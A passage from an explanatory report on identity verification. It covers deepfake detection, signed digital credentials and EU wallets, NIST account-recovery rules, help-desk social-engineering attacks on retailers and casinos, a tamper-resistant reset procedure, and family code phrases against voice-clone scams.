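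*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such instructions help, using a system that asks for random gestures and analyses the video. Six volunteers took part in 108 sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 with their faces swapped for someone else's by one of two programs. The system accepted 2 of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). With so few people and only two successful attacks, the real share of attacks accepted could be several times higher.

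The gestures made the fakes easier to detect. The detection software had an 87.8% chance of scoring a random attack session as more suspicious than a random genuine one while the person sat still, and a 98.8% chance during the gestures. But covering part of the face, which resembles one of NIST's suggestions, lowered this figure from 91% to 84% against one of the programs. Each instruction also took about a second longer to satisfy in attack sessions, and the delay was most revealing when people covered their faces. A verifier should test its instructions against current software and keep changing them.

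Commercial products have done better in laboratory tests based on a European standard for injection attacks. Biometric Update's *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* describes a test of 900 attempts, 300 of them by genuine users. No attack succeeded, and the product rejected two of the genuine attempts. If the other 600 were all attacks, the true success rate for attacks of those kinds could still be about 0.5%. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics biometric IAD certified by CLR Labs for High level protection* reports that another product also stopped every attack, in a test at a stricter level of the standard, and rejected 1.3% of genuine users.

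These results probably overstate how well products on the market perform, because companies announce the tests they pass, and fewer than a dozen had announced any. DHS's 2025 tests, which included weak products, covered spoofs shown to a camera. DHS has added a deepfake category, with testing due to extend into 2027, but had not said by its September 2026 announcement whether it would test injection attacks separately.

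Human interviewers may not reliably spot AI-generated faces. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 1,667 adults told real portraits from AI-made ones 85% of the time. People in their twenties scored about 88% and people in their sixties about 66%. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people scored only 54% on images chosen to be difficult. Both studies tested members of the public on still pictures, so a trained agent watching live video may do better or worse.

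One detection model in the study by Kim and colleagues caught every AI-made portrait but also labelled 22.7% of real photographs as AI. If 100 of 10,000 applicants used synthetic faces, a detector with those error rates would catch all 100 but also flag about 2,250 genuine applicants.

### Why a signature resists data mining

A signed digital credential avoids much of this, because the verifier no longer has to judge a picture of a document. Mobile driving licences and the EU Digital Identity Wallet, an app for storing official documents, are the main examples. A typical design works as follows:

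1. The phone creates a pair of matching numbers, called keys. The private key stays on the phone.
2. The issuer checks who the user is, then signs a bundle containing the user's details and the public key.
3. When a verifier asks for proof, it sends the phone a fresh random number. The user unlocks the credential with a PIN or fingerprint, and the phone signs the number with the private key.
4. The verifier checks the issuer's signature on the bundle and the phone's signature on the random number.

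Changing one letter of the name would invalidate the issuer's signature, so a forger cannot insert a victim's details. Someone who steals a copy of the bundle learns every fact in it but cannot sign the next random number without the private key. Unlike a personal question, this check still works when an attacker knows everything about the user except the private key and the PIN. The private key never appears in an email, a form or a public register, so a language model has no text from which to find or infer it.

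A passport chip offers only part of this protection. The signature on its data shows that a government issued the data, but presenting the passport requires no PIN, so anyone holding it can present it. NIST therefore requires another method, such as facial comparison, to link the passport to the applicant.

Signed credentials can still fail. A thief may have both the phone and the PIN, and an impostor who fools the issuer receives a valid credential in the victim's name. If an issuer enrolled people with a credit-file quiz, its signature would show only that someone had passed the quiz. Verifiers should find out how an issuer checks identity before relying on its signature.

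### Digital wallets in late 2026

EU law requires every member state to offer its citizens, residents and businesses at least one digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The European Commission's *European Digital Identity* still gives that date. *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a page from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), explains that using a wallet is voluntary and generally free, and that Estonians can keep using their ID cards and Mobile ID.

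Most countries will miss the 24 December deadline for the EU digital identity wallet. Latvia had planned a first version for December 2026, according to *EU Digital Identity Wallet*, a page from VARAM, the responsible ministry. On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported that a senior ministry official now expected the first half of 2027 and said that practically no country would meet the deadline.

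On 26 October, *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), an online tracker covering 37 jurisdictions, counted three wallets in production, eight in public pilots and 22 in closed pilots. Italy, France and Finland were furthest along in September, according to Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven*. Germany was aiming to launch on 2 January 2027, possibly with very limited functions, and Sweden in 2028 at the earliest.

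Some US states issue mobile driving licences, which NIST accepts as digital evidence. For now, a verifier in the United States or Europe can offer signed credentials as an option but will need other methods for most applicants.

### Exclusion and privacy

If one in four genuine users fails the remote check, a service with 10,000 genuine applicants has to help about 2,500 of them another way. At 15 minutes each, that would take 625 hours of staff time. A service that does not budget for that time will turn those people away.

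Temoshok and colleagues list many groups who may need help, including people with disabilities, older people, homeless people, victims of identity theft, and anyone without a computer, bank account or long credit history. Offering several methods leaves fewer people out, because each method excludes different people. A micro-deposit requires a bank account but no smartphone, and a posted code requires a reliable address but no bank account.

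For people who can't use any of the standard methods, NIST recommends trusted referees, who are trained staff with authority to decide unusual cases. If a woman's licence shows her maiden name, a referee can examine her marriage certificate and accept the difference. NIST also recommends letting applicants bring someone to vouch for them, such as a social worker who knows a homeless client. The service must first check that person's identity to at least the level the applicant needs. Services that enrol children must allow vouching, but for adults both referees and vouching are optional.

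An impostor can ask for a referee too. NIST requires services to record why they used one, train referees to notice forged documents and signs of coercion, and guard against staff who collude with applicants. A referee should not settle a doubtful case by asking about old addresses.

Facial checks pose a privacy risk even when they work. The service collects an image of a person's face and often a full scan of an identity document, and people cannot replace their faces if the images leak. NIST requires explicit consent and a published retention period, but it recommends, rather than requires, deleting biometric data when a user asks. It also recommends offering more than one way to complete the middle level, which lets people who object to automated face matching choose another method.

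Digital identity wallets can reduce the data people hand over. Someone buying alcohol could prove she is over 18 without giving her date of birth. But Mediafax's *Portofelul digital al UE ajunge pe telefoanele europenilor* describes a risk that organisations will start asking for official identification where they never needed it, because checking it has become easy. Privacy groups objected in March 2026 to draft rules that would make facial biometrics mandatory and weaken the EU wallet's protections against tracking, according to GDPRLocal's *EU Digital Identity Wallet*.

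### An applicant with a passport but no smartphone

Suppose a 71-year-old woman applies for an American government service that requires the middle assurance level. She has a passport with a chip, a bank account and an old laptop with a camera, but no smartphone, driving licence or credit history. The table shows her options.

| Route | Does it work? | What she has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Digital wallet | No | She has no phone to hold the credential |
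| Code posted to her home, with the passport as evidence | No | The code must go to an address taken from the evidence, and passports do not normally have an official home address on them |
| Visit to an office that can read the chip | Yes | An agent checks the signature and compares her face with the portrait |
| Visit to an office that cannot read the chip | Yes | The passport now counts as strong, so she also needs a fair piece, such as her bank account |
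| Video interview on the laptop | Yes | The agent inspects the passport and compares her face, and she reports the amount of a micro-deposit |

The office with a chip reader is the best choice. The passport is superior evidence and sufficient by itself, and the government's signature confirms her details, so she does not need a credit history. Meeting the agent in person rules out injected video.

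The two fallback routes differ in how much of her evidence has to be linked to her. At an office, the agent has to link only the strongest piece, her passport. Remotely, the service has to link every piece, so she needs both the facial comparison and the micro-deposit.

She can start the application on her laptop and finish it at the office. The service gives her a continuation code to print, and the agent uses this code, which has at least 64 random bits, to find her unfinished application. Afterwards, the service must write to a validated postal address or contact a validated phone number to tell her that someone has enrolled in her name. If an impostor enrolled with a forged passport, this notice might be her first warning.

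If she cannot travel and her laptop's video is too poor for an interview, her daughter could vouch for her, but only if the service allows this and the daughter proves her own identity first.

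## Recovering an account without personal questions

A service that already has a relationship with a customer can let her back into her account without asking about her life. It can give her a random recovery code when she signs up, or register a second phone. But these methods only help if the service also removes the old questions, because an attacker can choose the easiest way in.

### Why one weak path spoils the others

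Suppose a bank offers locked-out customers three ways back in, and any one of them is enough: a recovery code they printed at sign-up, a code sent by text message, and the name of their first pet. An attacker has a 0.1% chance of getting hold of the printed code and a 1% chance of diverting the text message. For the pet's name, we can use the earlier figure of 11% for an attacker who researches customers. If the three chances are independent, the attacker gets in by at least one path with probability:

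1 − (1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.11) = 12.0%

| Change to the recovery paths | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Remove the printed code | 11.9% |
| Make the text message ten times harder to divert | 11.2% |
| Remove the pet question | 1.1% |
| Remove the pet question and require both codes | 0.001% |

The first result hardly depends on the assumption that the paths are independent. Whatever their overlap, the chance is between 11%, the largest of the three individual chances, and 12.1%, their sum. Independence matters much more in the last row, because a thief who steals a handbag containing both the phone and the printed code can pass both checks.

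A bank gains little by requiring a fingerprint and a registered device at login if someone can still get into the account by answering a question about the customer's pet.

### Saved and issued codes

NIST covers recovery in the companion volume to its identity-proofing rules. In it, Temoshok and colleagues recognise four general methods, none of which uses a personal question:

- **Saved recovery code:** the service issues it at sign-up and the user keeps it.
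- **Issued recovery code:** the service sends it when the user needs it, to an address registered beforehand.
- **Recovery contact:** the service sends the code to a trustee, someone the user chose in advance.
- **Repeated identity proofing:** the user goes through part of the original identity check again.

A service may add its own recovery method, such as a conversation with a support agent, but only on the basis of a documented risk analysis.

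A saved code must contain at least 64 random bits. The user should keep it offline, for example on paper, because an attacker with the full record could find a photograph of it in a mailbox. The service stores only a hashed copy, accepts the code once, and then issues a new one.

An issued code must have at least six random digits. It expires after 10 minutes if the service sends it by text or voice call, after 24 hours by email, and after 21 days by post within the contiguous United States. The service must confirm that the user can receive messages at a new address before registering it, and must let users register at least two addresses.

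NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* limits consecutive failed tries to 100, though services may set a lower limit. The table shows what an attacker could achieve by using all 100.

| | Six digits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Possible codes | 1 million | 18 quintillion |
| Chance of guessing one code | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 184 quadrillion |
| Accounts opened out of a million attacked | About 100 | Almost certainly none |

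A six-digit code is therefore enough for one account but rather weak for a service with millions of accounts. With a limit of ten tries, the attacker would open about 10 accounts instead of 100.

The limit only works if requesting a new code doesn't reset the count. If it did, an attacker who requested a code every day for a year and made 100 guesses at each would have a 3.6% chance of breaking into a given account. NIST forbids such resets for login codes sent to a phone, and a service should apply the same rule to recovery codes.

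The extra length of a saved code also matters if someone steals the file of hashed codes, because the limit on tries no longer applies. At the 2013 price used earlier, trying every 64-bit code would cost about $250 million if the service deliberately makes each check slow, but about $16,000 if it uses a single fast hash.

Theft is a greater danger than guessing for both kinds of code. A criminal can set up a fake website that asks for the code and passes it on to the real site, or persuade a phone company to move the victim's number to another phone. NIST recommends looking for signs of a recent number transfer before sending a login code by phone, and the same check makes sense before account recovery.

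### What the rules require before and after a recovery

A single code is enough to recover an account protected only by a password. Anyone who controls a mailbox can therefore take over every password-only account that sends recovery codes there. NIST bans email for login codes but still permits it for recovery codes.

If an account supports two-factor login, Temoshok and colleagues require one of the following:

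1. two codes obtained by different methods, such as a saved code and an issued one
2. one code plus a login method that still works, such as the password
3. repeated identity proofing, if the service proofed the user originally

A texted code and an emailed code do not satisfy the first option, because both are issued codes. The second option is weak if it accepts the account password with an emailed code, because a malware log may contain both the account password and the mailbox password. A service that protects valuable accounts can refuse to accept a password with an emailed code.

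If the service repeats identity proofing, it must apply the same standard as before and confirm that the claimant matches the existing account. It may skip to the final step, linking the person to the evidence, if it has kept a biometric sample or a good enough copy of the original document.

A user whose identity the service never verified does not have that option. If she has lost her saved code, no longer controls any registered address, and has no trustee, she cannot recover the account under the rules. Free webmail providers once kept personal questions partly to avoid telling customers that they could not get back into their accounts.

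Every recovery must trigger a notice telling the user what to do if she did not request it. The service must support at least two notification addresses per account, and it sends the notice to all the registered ones except postal addresses. It must also send the notice by post if the account's only other address is the one that received the recovery code. Otherwise a thief who controlled that address could delete the only warning. A letter takes days to arrive, so it may help the victim limit the damage but not prevent the break-in.

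### How many honest users get back in

The best usability evidence still comes from Google, where codes let more people back into their accounts than security questions did. Codes sent by text message succeeded 81% of the time. Some of the people who fail with a code will have given up the phone number it goes to, as Malik had.

Requiring two codes makes recovery harder. Suppose 60% of locked-out users can find the code they saved, and 81% can receive a text. If the two are independent, 49% can do both. If everyone else then repeats identity proofing and 75% of them pass, as in the DHS tests, a total of 87% recover their accounts. The remaining 13% need help from a person.

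The 60% is an assumption. A service can measure the real figure by occasionally asking logged-in users to find their saved code. Users who can't find it should get a new one while they still have access.

### Second devices and passkeys

NIST recommends encouraging users to keep at least two separate means of logging in, so they can avoid account recovery if they lose one. A user who loses her phone, for example, can log in with her laptop and register a new phone. NIST doesn't count this as account recovery, because she has proved control of something already linked to the account.

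Suppose 50,000 of a bank's customers lose their phone each year, and for one in ten of them the second device is also missing or broken. The bank then has 5,000 recoveries to handle instead of 50,000. The reduction is smaller if customers keep both devices in the same bag, because they are more likely to lose both at once.

Before a user can register the new phone, NIST requires them to authenticate at the strength the phone will provide or the highest the account currently supports, whichever is lower. The service then sends a notice through a separate channel.

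Passkeys make the login itself much harder to steal. A passkey is a private key that signs a random number from the website. Each key works only with the website that registered it, so a fake site receives nothing it can use on the real one.

A passkey stored on only one device is lost if the device is lost. Many passkeys therefore sync to the user's other devices through a platform account, such as an Apple or Google account. When the user buys a new phone, she signs in to the platform account and her passkeys return, so her bank does not have to run a recovery process.

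A customer who has lost both her devices and access to the platform account that syncs her passkeys has to recover that account first, so the platform's recovery process now protects every synced passkey. If the account holds passkeys for 40 other accounts, an attacker with a 1% chance of recovering it has the same chance of opening all 40, unless the platform also requires something such as the passcode of one of her old devices. The bank can't change the platform's recovery rules and may not even know what they are.

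NIST allows keys that users can copy between devices at its lower two levels of login security but not at the highest. A bank could likewise accept synced passkeys for everyday use but, for very large payments, require a key that can't leave its device. Customers who make such payments would then need two of these keys, in case they lose one.

### Help desks that accept personal facts

Even companies with strong logins have IT help desks that can reset them over the phone. When an employee loses the phone she uses to log in, she calls the help desk, and an agent has to decide whether she is who she says she is. Many agents do this by asking for personal facts.

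The clearest documented case is the April 2025 attack on the Co-op, a British retailer owned by its members. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the Co-op's chief digital information officer, Rob Elsey, confirmed that attackers had impersonated a colleague and correctly answered "a number of security questions" to get the colleague's account reset. They began misusing the account about an hour later. The company detected them within minutes and stopped them from deploying ransomware, but they copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth. The company restricted its own systems to contain the attack, which cost it an estimated £285 million in revenue and £107 million in profit, according to Co-op (2026).

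Eight days earlier, attackers had got into Marks & Spencer (M&S). Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the same House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee that they used "sophisticated impersonation", posing as a particular person and using that person's details. He said the entry point also involved a third party. Security Magazine's *Marks & Spencer Hackers Tricked IT Workers Into Resetting Passwords* (2025) reported that attackers had deceived IT workers at both companies.

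M&S first estimated that the attack would reduce its profit by £300 million before insurance. That estimate looks about right based on Marks & Spencer's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026). Adjusted profit fell from £881.1 million to £671.4 million, and the second figure includes £100 million of insurance money. Without that money, profit would have fallen by about £310 million, though the attack may not explain the whole drop. M&S also recorded £131.3 million of incident costs, which it excludes from adjusted profit.

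The evidence about what the help desk asked is weaker for MGM Resorts, the casino company attacked in September 2023. The Star's *MGM Resorts hackers broke in after tricking IT service desk* (2023) carries a Bloomberg report in which the security chief of Okta, MGM's login provider, said the attack began with the help desk. An anonymous former employee said staff could get a password reset by giving their name, employee number and date of birth. MGM declined to comment on that claim.

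MGM expected the attack to reduce its profit by $100 million, and also spent less than $10 million on consultants and lawyers (Palmeri, 2023). The thieves took customers' Social Security numbers and passport data, according to The Record's *MGM Resorts says cyberattack cost $100 million*. A help desk that accepts personal facts as proof of identity can therefore lead to the theft of facts that other verifiers rely on.

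The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes a claim by Clorox, a maker of cleaning products, against Cognizant, which ran its help desk. Clorox's rules required agents to direct callers to an identity-checking tool or, if it was unavailable, ask for their username and their manager's name. Clorox alleges that on 11 August 2023 agents repeatedly reset one employee's passwords and second login factor without any check. It says they also changed the phone number that received login codes and never sent the required notices to the employee or the manager. The attacker then allegedly used the same approach to take over the account of someone in IT security.

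Clorox is claiming $380 million in damages. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow range of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, and that Clorox's own security was inept. Whoever is right, following the written rules might not have stopped an attacker, who could probably find an employee's manager on a networking site and guess a username from the company's email addresses.

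Investigators have linked several of these attacks to a loose group called Scattered Spider. FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory by American and allied agencies, updated in July 2025, describes callers who prepare with personal information from social media, commercial research tools and leaked databases. They may call several times to learn what the help desk asks before requesting a reset. Security researchers at Google Cloud noticed that such callers often asked agents to repeat a question and then paused at length, probably to look up the answer. An agent might find a long pause suspicious, but a caller whose software has already compiled a profile has less reason to pause.

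Agents can't rely on recognising a colleague's voice either, since software can clone it.

### A reset procedure that agents cannot waive

Advice to help desks has shifted from asking better questions towards using checks that don't depend on what the caller says. The American Hospital Association (2024) treats calling the employee back on the number on record as the minimum before resetting a password or registering a new device, and suggests contacting the employee's supervisor as well. Google Cloud also recommends call backs and notices, and warns against accepting a date of birth or the last four digits of a Social Security number.

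These checks still fail if an agent can skip them for a caller who sounds desperate. A safer design leaves the agent to take the request and lets software control the reset:

1. The agent opens a request but has no permission to change a password, a login device or a phone number.
2. The software ends the call and rings the number on record. It ignores any number the caller offers and any number changed in the past few weeks.
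3. The software asks the manager listed in the staff records to confirm the request after speaking to the employee.
4. The software notifies the employee at every registered address and waits four hours. Anyone who receives the notice can cancel the reset.
5. The software carries out the reset, and sends any further request for the same account that week to the security team.

Okta's *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications* recommends a restricted role for front-line agents, which supports the first step. The fifth step would have interrupted the series of resets that Clorox describes.

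| Step | Which impostor it stops | What it costs the honest employee |
|---|---|---|
| Call back | One who knows the facts but doesn't control the registered phone | She can't pass if that phone is the one she has lost |
| Manager's confirmation | One who has diverted the phone number | She waits until the manager answers, perhaps overnight |
| Delay | One whose request someone notices in time | She loses four hours of work |
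| Notification | One who relies on nobody noticing | Very little, apart from reading the message |

An employee who can't complete these steps needs another route, which must not be easier. HHS, the US health department, notes that some hospitals make staff come to the help desk in person, and the American Hospital Association says one large health system introduced this rule after an attack. A visit stops remote impostors but requires the employee to travel, and someone who works 500 miles away may need to repeat identity proofing instead. A video call is more convenient, but the company then has to detect synthetic video too.

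HHS also warns that impostors may claim to be too busy for a call back. If the software doesn't let agents skip the call, they don't need to be good at judging such excuses.

A rough calculation shows how much exceptions matter. Suppose an impostor has a 2% chance of diverting the registered number, a 10% chance of fooling the manager, and a 30% chance that nobody reads the notice in time. If these events are independent, the impostor succeeds 0.06% of the time. If one agent in 20 were able and willing to skip the procedure, the impostor would succeed on a single call at least 5% of the time, about 80 times as often.

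The delay is the step that employees are most likely to resent, so its cost is worth estimating. Norman said that about 50,000 people work on M&S's systems. If 1,000 employees a year in a company of that size lost every means of logging in, and each lost four hours of work worth £20 an hour, the delay would cost £80,000 a year. It would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of an attack costing £300 million by more than 1 in 3,750.

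Applying the delay to every forgotten password would be harder to justify. With 50,000 resets a year, it would cost £4 million and have to lower the yearly chance of an attack by 1.3 percentage points to break even. The company should let anyone who still has a working login device reset their password immediately, and keep the full procedure for people who don't have one.

Administrators' accounts need stricter checks because they give access to much of the network. The Independent reported that, after the attacks on British retailers, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to review how they reset passwords, particularly for these accounts. A company has few administrators, so requiring them to appear in person causes relatively little inconvenience.

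A bank's customers have no manager who can confirm a request, so the bank can instead ask for a saved code or compare the customer's face with the portrait it checked when she opened the account. Once she is back in, it can let her see her balance and pay small bills immediately but hold large transfers for a few days so that the notices have time to reach her.

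## Checking a familiar person with a shared memory or an agreed phrase

A father who gets a call from an unknown number, apparently from his daughter, has no staff records or reset software to verify who is calling. He could once rely on her voice, but scammers can now copy a voice from a short recording and make it say anything. He can still ask about a memory they share, or ask for an agreed phrase, a word or phrase they chose in advance to identify each other.

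### How well people recognise a cloned voice

Most people cannot reliably tell a good clone from the person it imitates. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people. Listeners who heard a person's real voice and a clone of it thought both clips came from the same person about 80% of the time. Other listeners, asked whether single clips were real or AI-generated, recognised 61% of the clones but also mistook about a third of the real voices for AI.

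*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested voice clones made from about four minutes of speech per person. In an experiment that mixed three kinds of voice, listeners labelled as human 72% of real voices, 70% of clones, and only 39% of synthetic voices that imitated nobody in particular.

The largest study so far, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), is more encouraging. It collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 people, who heard pairs of recordings and said whether the speaker was the same. The first recording in each pair was a real one of a public figure.

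| Second recording | Listeners who said "same speaker" |
|---|---|
| Same person, real | 69% |
| Same person, cloned | 59% |
| Different person of the same sex and a similar accent and age, real | 26% |

On these figures, a listener is 2.7 times as likely to say "same speaker" when hearing the real person as when hearing a similar-sounding stranger, but only 1.2 times as likely as when hearing a clone. By Bayes' rule, recognising the voice should barely change the father's confidence that the caller is who they claim to be if the caller might be using a clone.

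Parents may do better than this with their own children, because people match familiar voices more accurately than unfamiliar ones, and in 78% of Tang and Groh's trials the listener had not identified the public figure. However, *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 listening studies, including one in which participants who knew the speaker, a university professor, recognised the clone only 37% of the time. Many of the other studies reported accuracy between 60% and 80%.

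Practice does not seem to help people much in recognising AI speech. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 30 people heard 12 minutes of clips labelled as human or AI, and afterwards they were hardly any better at telling the two apart. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people listened to short scam calls and were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They listened for pauses and filler words, which the AI clips also contained. That study was small and used generic voices, but it suggests that common tips for spotting a fake can mislead.

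Losing these checks would hurt blind people more, because they often cannot use checks that rely on a camera. A participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of identity checks in government services, worried that voice verification might be the most vulnerable to AI attack. A spoken phrase works equally well for someone who cannot see a screen, and another participant's family had adopted code words after scammers made fake emergency calls to older people she knew.

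### The Ferrari call

In July 2024 an executive at the carmaker Ferrari received WhatsApp messages about a secret acquisition. They appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but the number was unfamiliar. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) describes the phone call that followed. The caller convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent. He said that he was using another phone because the matter was confidential and that the deal required a currency-hedge transaction.

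The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the voice. He apologised, said he needed to identify the caller, and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier (*Decalogue of Complexity*, by Alberto Felice De Toni). The call ended abruptly. This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the episode, and Ferrari declined to comment.

It was a good question because the fact was recent, few people knew it, and the answer was too unusual to guess. But it still depended on this impostor not having the answer. If Vigna had also recommended the book by email, an attacker with a copy of his mailbox could have used a language model to find the title while the executive waited.

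### Why an agreed phrase is stronger than a memory

Someone improvising a question has only a few seconds to think of a shared memory that nobody recorded and a stranger couldn't guess. A frightened parent is more likely to ask something an attacker could look up or guess, such as the dog's name. Suppose the attacker's records contain the answers to 30% of the questions people improvise, and the attacker guesses 5% of the rest. The attacker then passes 30% + 70% × 5%, or 33.5%, of the time. If the agreed phrase is two words chosen at random from the list of 7,776 used earlier, a single guess has about a 1 in 60 million chance of being right.

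A shared memory also stops being a safe check once someone says it aloud. If the daughter tells her father that the neighbours' dog ate the sausages, anyone who overhears her can give the same answer next time. He then needs another unrecorded memory, whereas they could agree on a new phrase in a minute.

An impostor who asks the first question can also get the other person to reveal a private fact of the impostor's choosing, as Alexander and Goldberg (2007) pointed out in *Improved User Authentication in Off-The-Record Messaging*. The victim may realise afterwards that something was wrong, but by then the impostor has the answer.

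The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) and FBI (2025) both advise families to create a secret word or phrase. The 2024 notice also tells people to listen closely to a caller's tone and word choice, but the listening studies give little reason to rely on this. Some consumer advice, such as ABC15's *How to protect your family from AI voice-cloning scams*, suggests either a family phrase or an improvised question. The question is a reasonable substitute for people who have not agreed on a phrase, but it protects them less.

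### A procedure for two people

The father and daughter could set up and use a phrase like this:

1. They roll dice to pick four words from a long list, two for a challenge and two for a reply. The challenge might be "copper lantern" and the reply "velvet harbour".
2. They exchange the words face to face, away from any device that might record or transcribe them.
3. They never put the words in a message, an email, a photograph or a notes app. Either of them can keep a paper copy at home.
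4. They agree to use the words whenever a call involves money, a login code, secrecy or an emergency.
5. On such a call, the father says the challenge and waits for his daughter's reply.
6. If the reply is wrong or doesn't come, he hangs up and rings her on the number he already has.
7. After any use, including a failed one, they choose new words the next time they meet.

Choosing the phrase at random matters because people otherwise tend to pick something meaningful. Hany Farid, one of the researchers in the study by Barrington and colleagues, uses a code word with his wife and recommends a private joke, according to Nova's *Измамите с AI вече имитират гласа ви* (2026), a Bulgarian report on a BBC story. A private joke is easy to remember, but it is also a shared memory, and couples repeat their jokes in messages, where two random words are unlikely to appear already.

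Farid's rule for when to ask is more useful. He asks his wife for the agreed word if she calls to say she has had an accident and needs money at once, but not if she calls to ask for milk.

If two people share a single code word, whoever says it first reveals it, and an impostor can repeat it. Separate challenge and reply words let a father speak first without revealing the word that identifies his daughter. They also protect her, because she should give the reply only to someone who has said the challenge. If she also wants to check her father when he rings, they need a second pair of words.

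An impostor who fails the check still learns the challenge. If a father has challenged a caller posing as his daughter, that caller could ring the daughter in his voice and use the challenge to obtain her reply. He should therefore warn her the same day, and they should both stop using those words. People who rarely meet can agree on several pairs of challenges and replies at once and use them in order.

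Ringing back on a known number needs no preparation and would expose most impostors. An agreed phrase is most useful when the caller has already explained why that number won't work, as when someone claiming to be a man's daughter says she has lost her phone. If he gets no answer on her number and the caller doesn't give the correct reply, he can ring someone who may be with his daughter before he sends any money.

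### How a phrase can fail

The person who receives the call may not think to use the phrase. In September 2025 a mother in Buffalo, New York, got a call from someone who sounded like her 16-year-old son, crying that his friend was dead. A stranger then came on the line, said he had killed the friend, and threatened to kill her son unless she brought $7,500 to a car park. Nova reports that the family already had a code word for such a call, but she was too panicked to think of asking for it. She had almost reached the meeting place when her son's brother reached him at a football game.

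Even if she had remembered the word, the stranger could have refused to put the boy back on the line. Families also need a rule for that case, such as having a second person call around while the first keeps the caller talking. Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer who avoided a similar scam in 2023, told the BBC that such callers demand immediate action and untraceable payment, and try to control whom the victim talks to. That control stops the victim from making the call that would expose the fraud.

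Better detection of fake voices would not solve this problem. TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* describes a 2026 study by Fred Heiding and colleagues in which up to 36.1% of participants said they would go along with an AI-powered "relative in distress" call, or were unsure. How persuasive the call was mattered more than how human the voice sounded. The study measured stated intentions rather than actual payments, but a marketing professor interviewed in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) also says that a familiar voice lowers people's defences. It is therefore safer to require the correct reply before sending any money, however real the call seems, than to rely on the listener becoming suspicious.

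People also forget the words. Two words are easier to remember than the long random codes described earlier, but a family may go years without needing them. Standart's *Чувате детето си по телефона?* advises relatives to remind each other of the word from time to time and to discuss how they would react to such a call. They should do this in person.

Real relatives can forget the reply, so a wrong one is a reason to ring back, not proof of fraud. Suppose 80 of 100 urgent requests for money come from scammers and 20 from real relatives, and 30% of the relatives forget the reply. If no scammer knows it, 86 callers fail the check, and 6 of them (7%) are relatives who need help.

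An impostor may try to coax out the agreed phrase. Someone posing as a daughter might say she can't remember it and beg for the first letter, or suggest agreeing on a new one now. Alexander and Goldberg recommend giving any reminder by the same route as the original secret. For a phrase agreed in person, that means giving no hints over the phone.

A relay attack defeats even a perfectly random phrase. The impostor rings the father in the daughter's voice and, at the same time, rings the daughter in the father's voice:

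1. The father, suspicious, says "copper lantern" to the caller.
2. The impostor says "copper lantern" to the real daughter.
3. She hears the right challenge and answers "velvet harbour".
4. The impostor repeats "velvet harbour" to the father, who sends the money.

The same trick works with any question about a shared memory. The impostor needs no prior knowledge, but the daughter must answer her phone at the right moment and not wonder why her father is testing her. If the father hangs up and calls the number he already has for his daughter, he will normally reach her directly. He should do this before making a large payment, even if the caller answered correctly.

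### Comparing phrases without saying them

Software can check whether two people know the same phrase without revealing either person's phrase to the other or to anyone listening. Alexander and Goldberg added this check to Off-the-Record Messaging, a tool that encrypts online chats, using the socialist millionaires' protocol. The protocol is named after a puzzle in which two millionaires want to know whether they are equally rich without disclosing their wealth.

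The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime number. Raising a number to a secret power is then easy, but working out the power from the result is practically impossible. Both phones start with the same public number, g₁.

1. The father and daughter each type the phrase into the app. Each phone combines it with an identifier for the chat session and the fingerprints of both phones' encryption keys, which are short codes that identify the keys. The phone turns the combination into a number, x on the father's phone and y on the daughter's.
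2. The father's phone picks secret random numbers a₂ and a₃, and sends g₁^a₂ and g₁^a₃. The daughter's phone does the same with b₂ and b₃. Each phone raises the numbers it receives to its own secret powers, so both obtain g₂ = g₁^(a₂b₂) and g₃ = g₁^(a₃b₃).
3. The father's phone picks another random number, a, and sends P_a = g₃^a and Q_a = g₁^a × g₂^x. The daughter's phone picks b and sends P_b = g₃^b and Q_b = g₁^b × g₂^y. The random numbers hide x and y.
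4. The father's phone sends (Q_a / Q_b)^a₃, and the daughter's sends (Q_a / Q_b)^b₃. Each phone raises what it receives to its own power, a₃ or b₃, so both obtain R = (Q_a / Q_b)^(a₃b₃).
5. Each phone checks whether R equals P_a / P_b.

Substituting the earlier values shows why the check works:

R = (P_a / P_b) × g₂^(a₃b₃(x − y))

If the phrases match, x − y is zero, the last factor is 1, and R equals P_a / P_b. If they differ, the last factor looks random, so the exchange reveals only that the phrases are different, not how close they were. Each message also includes a mathematical proof that the phone followed the rules, without revealing its secret numbers. The whole exchange took about 2.4 seconds of computing on a 2007 desktop.

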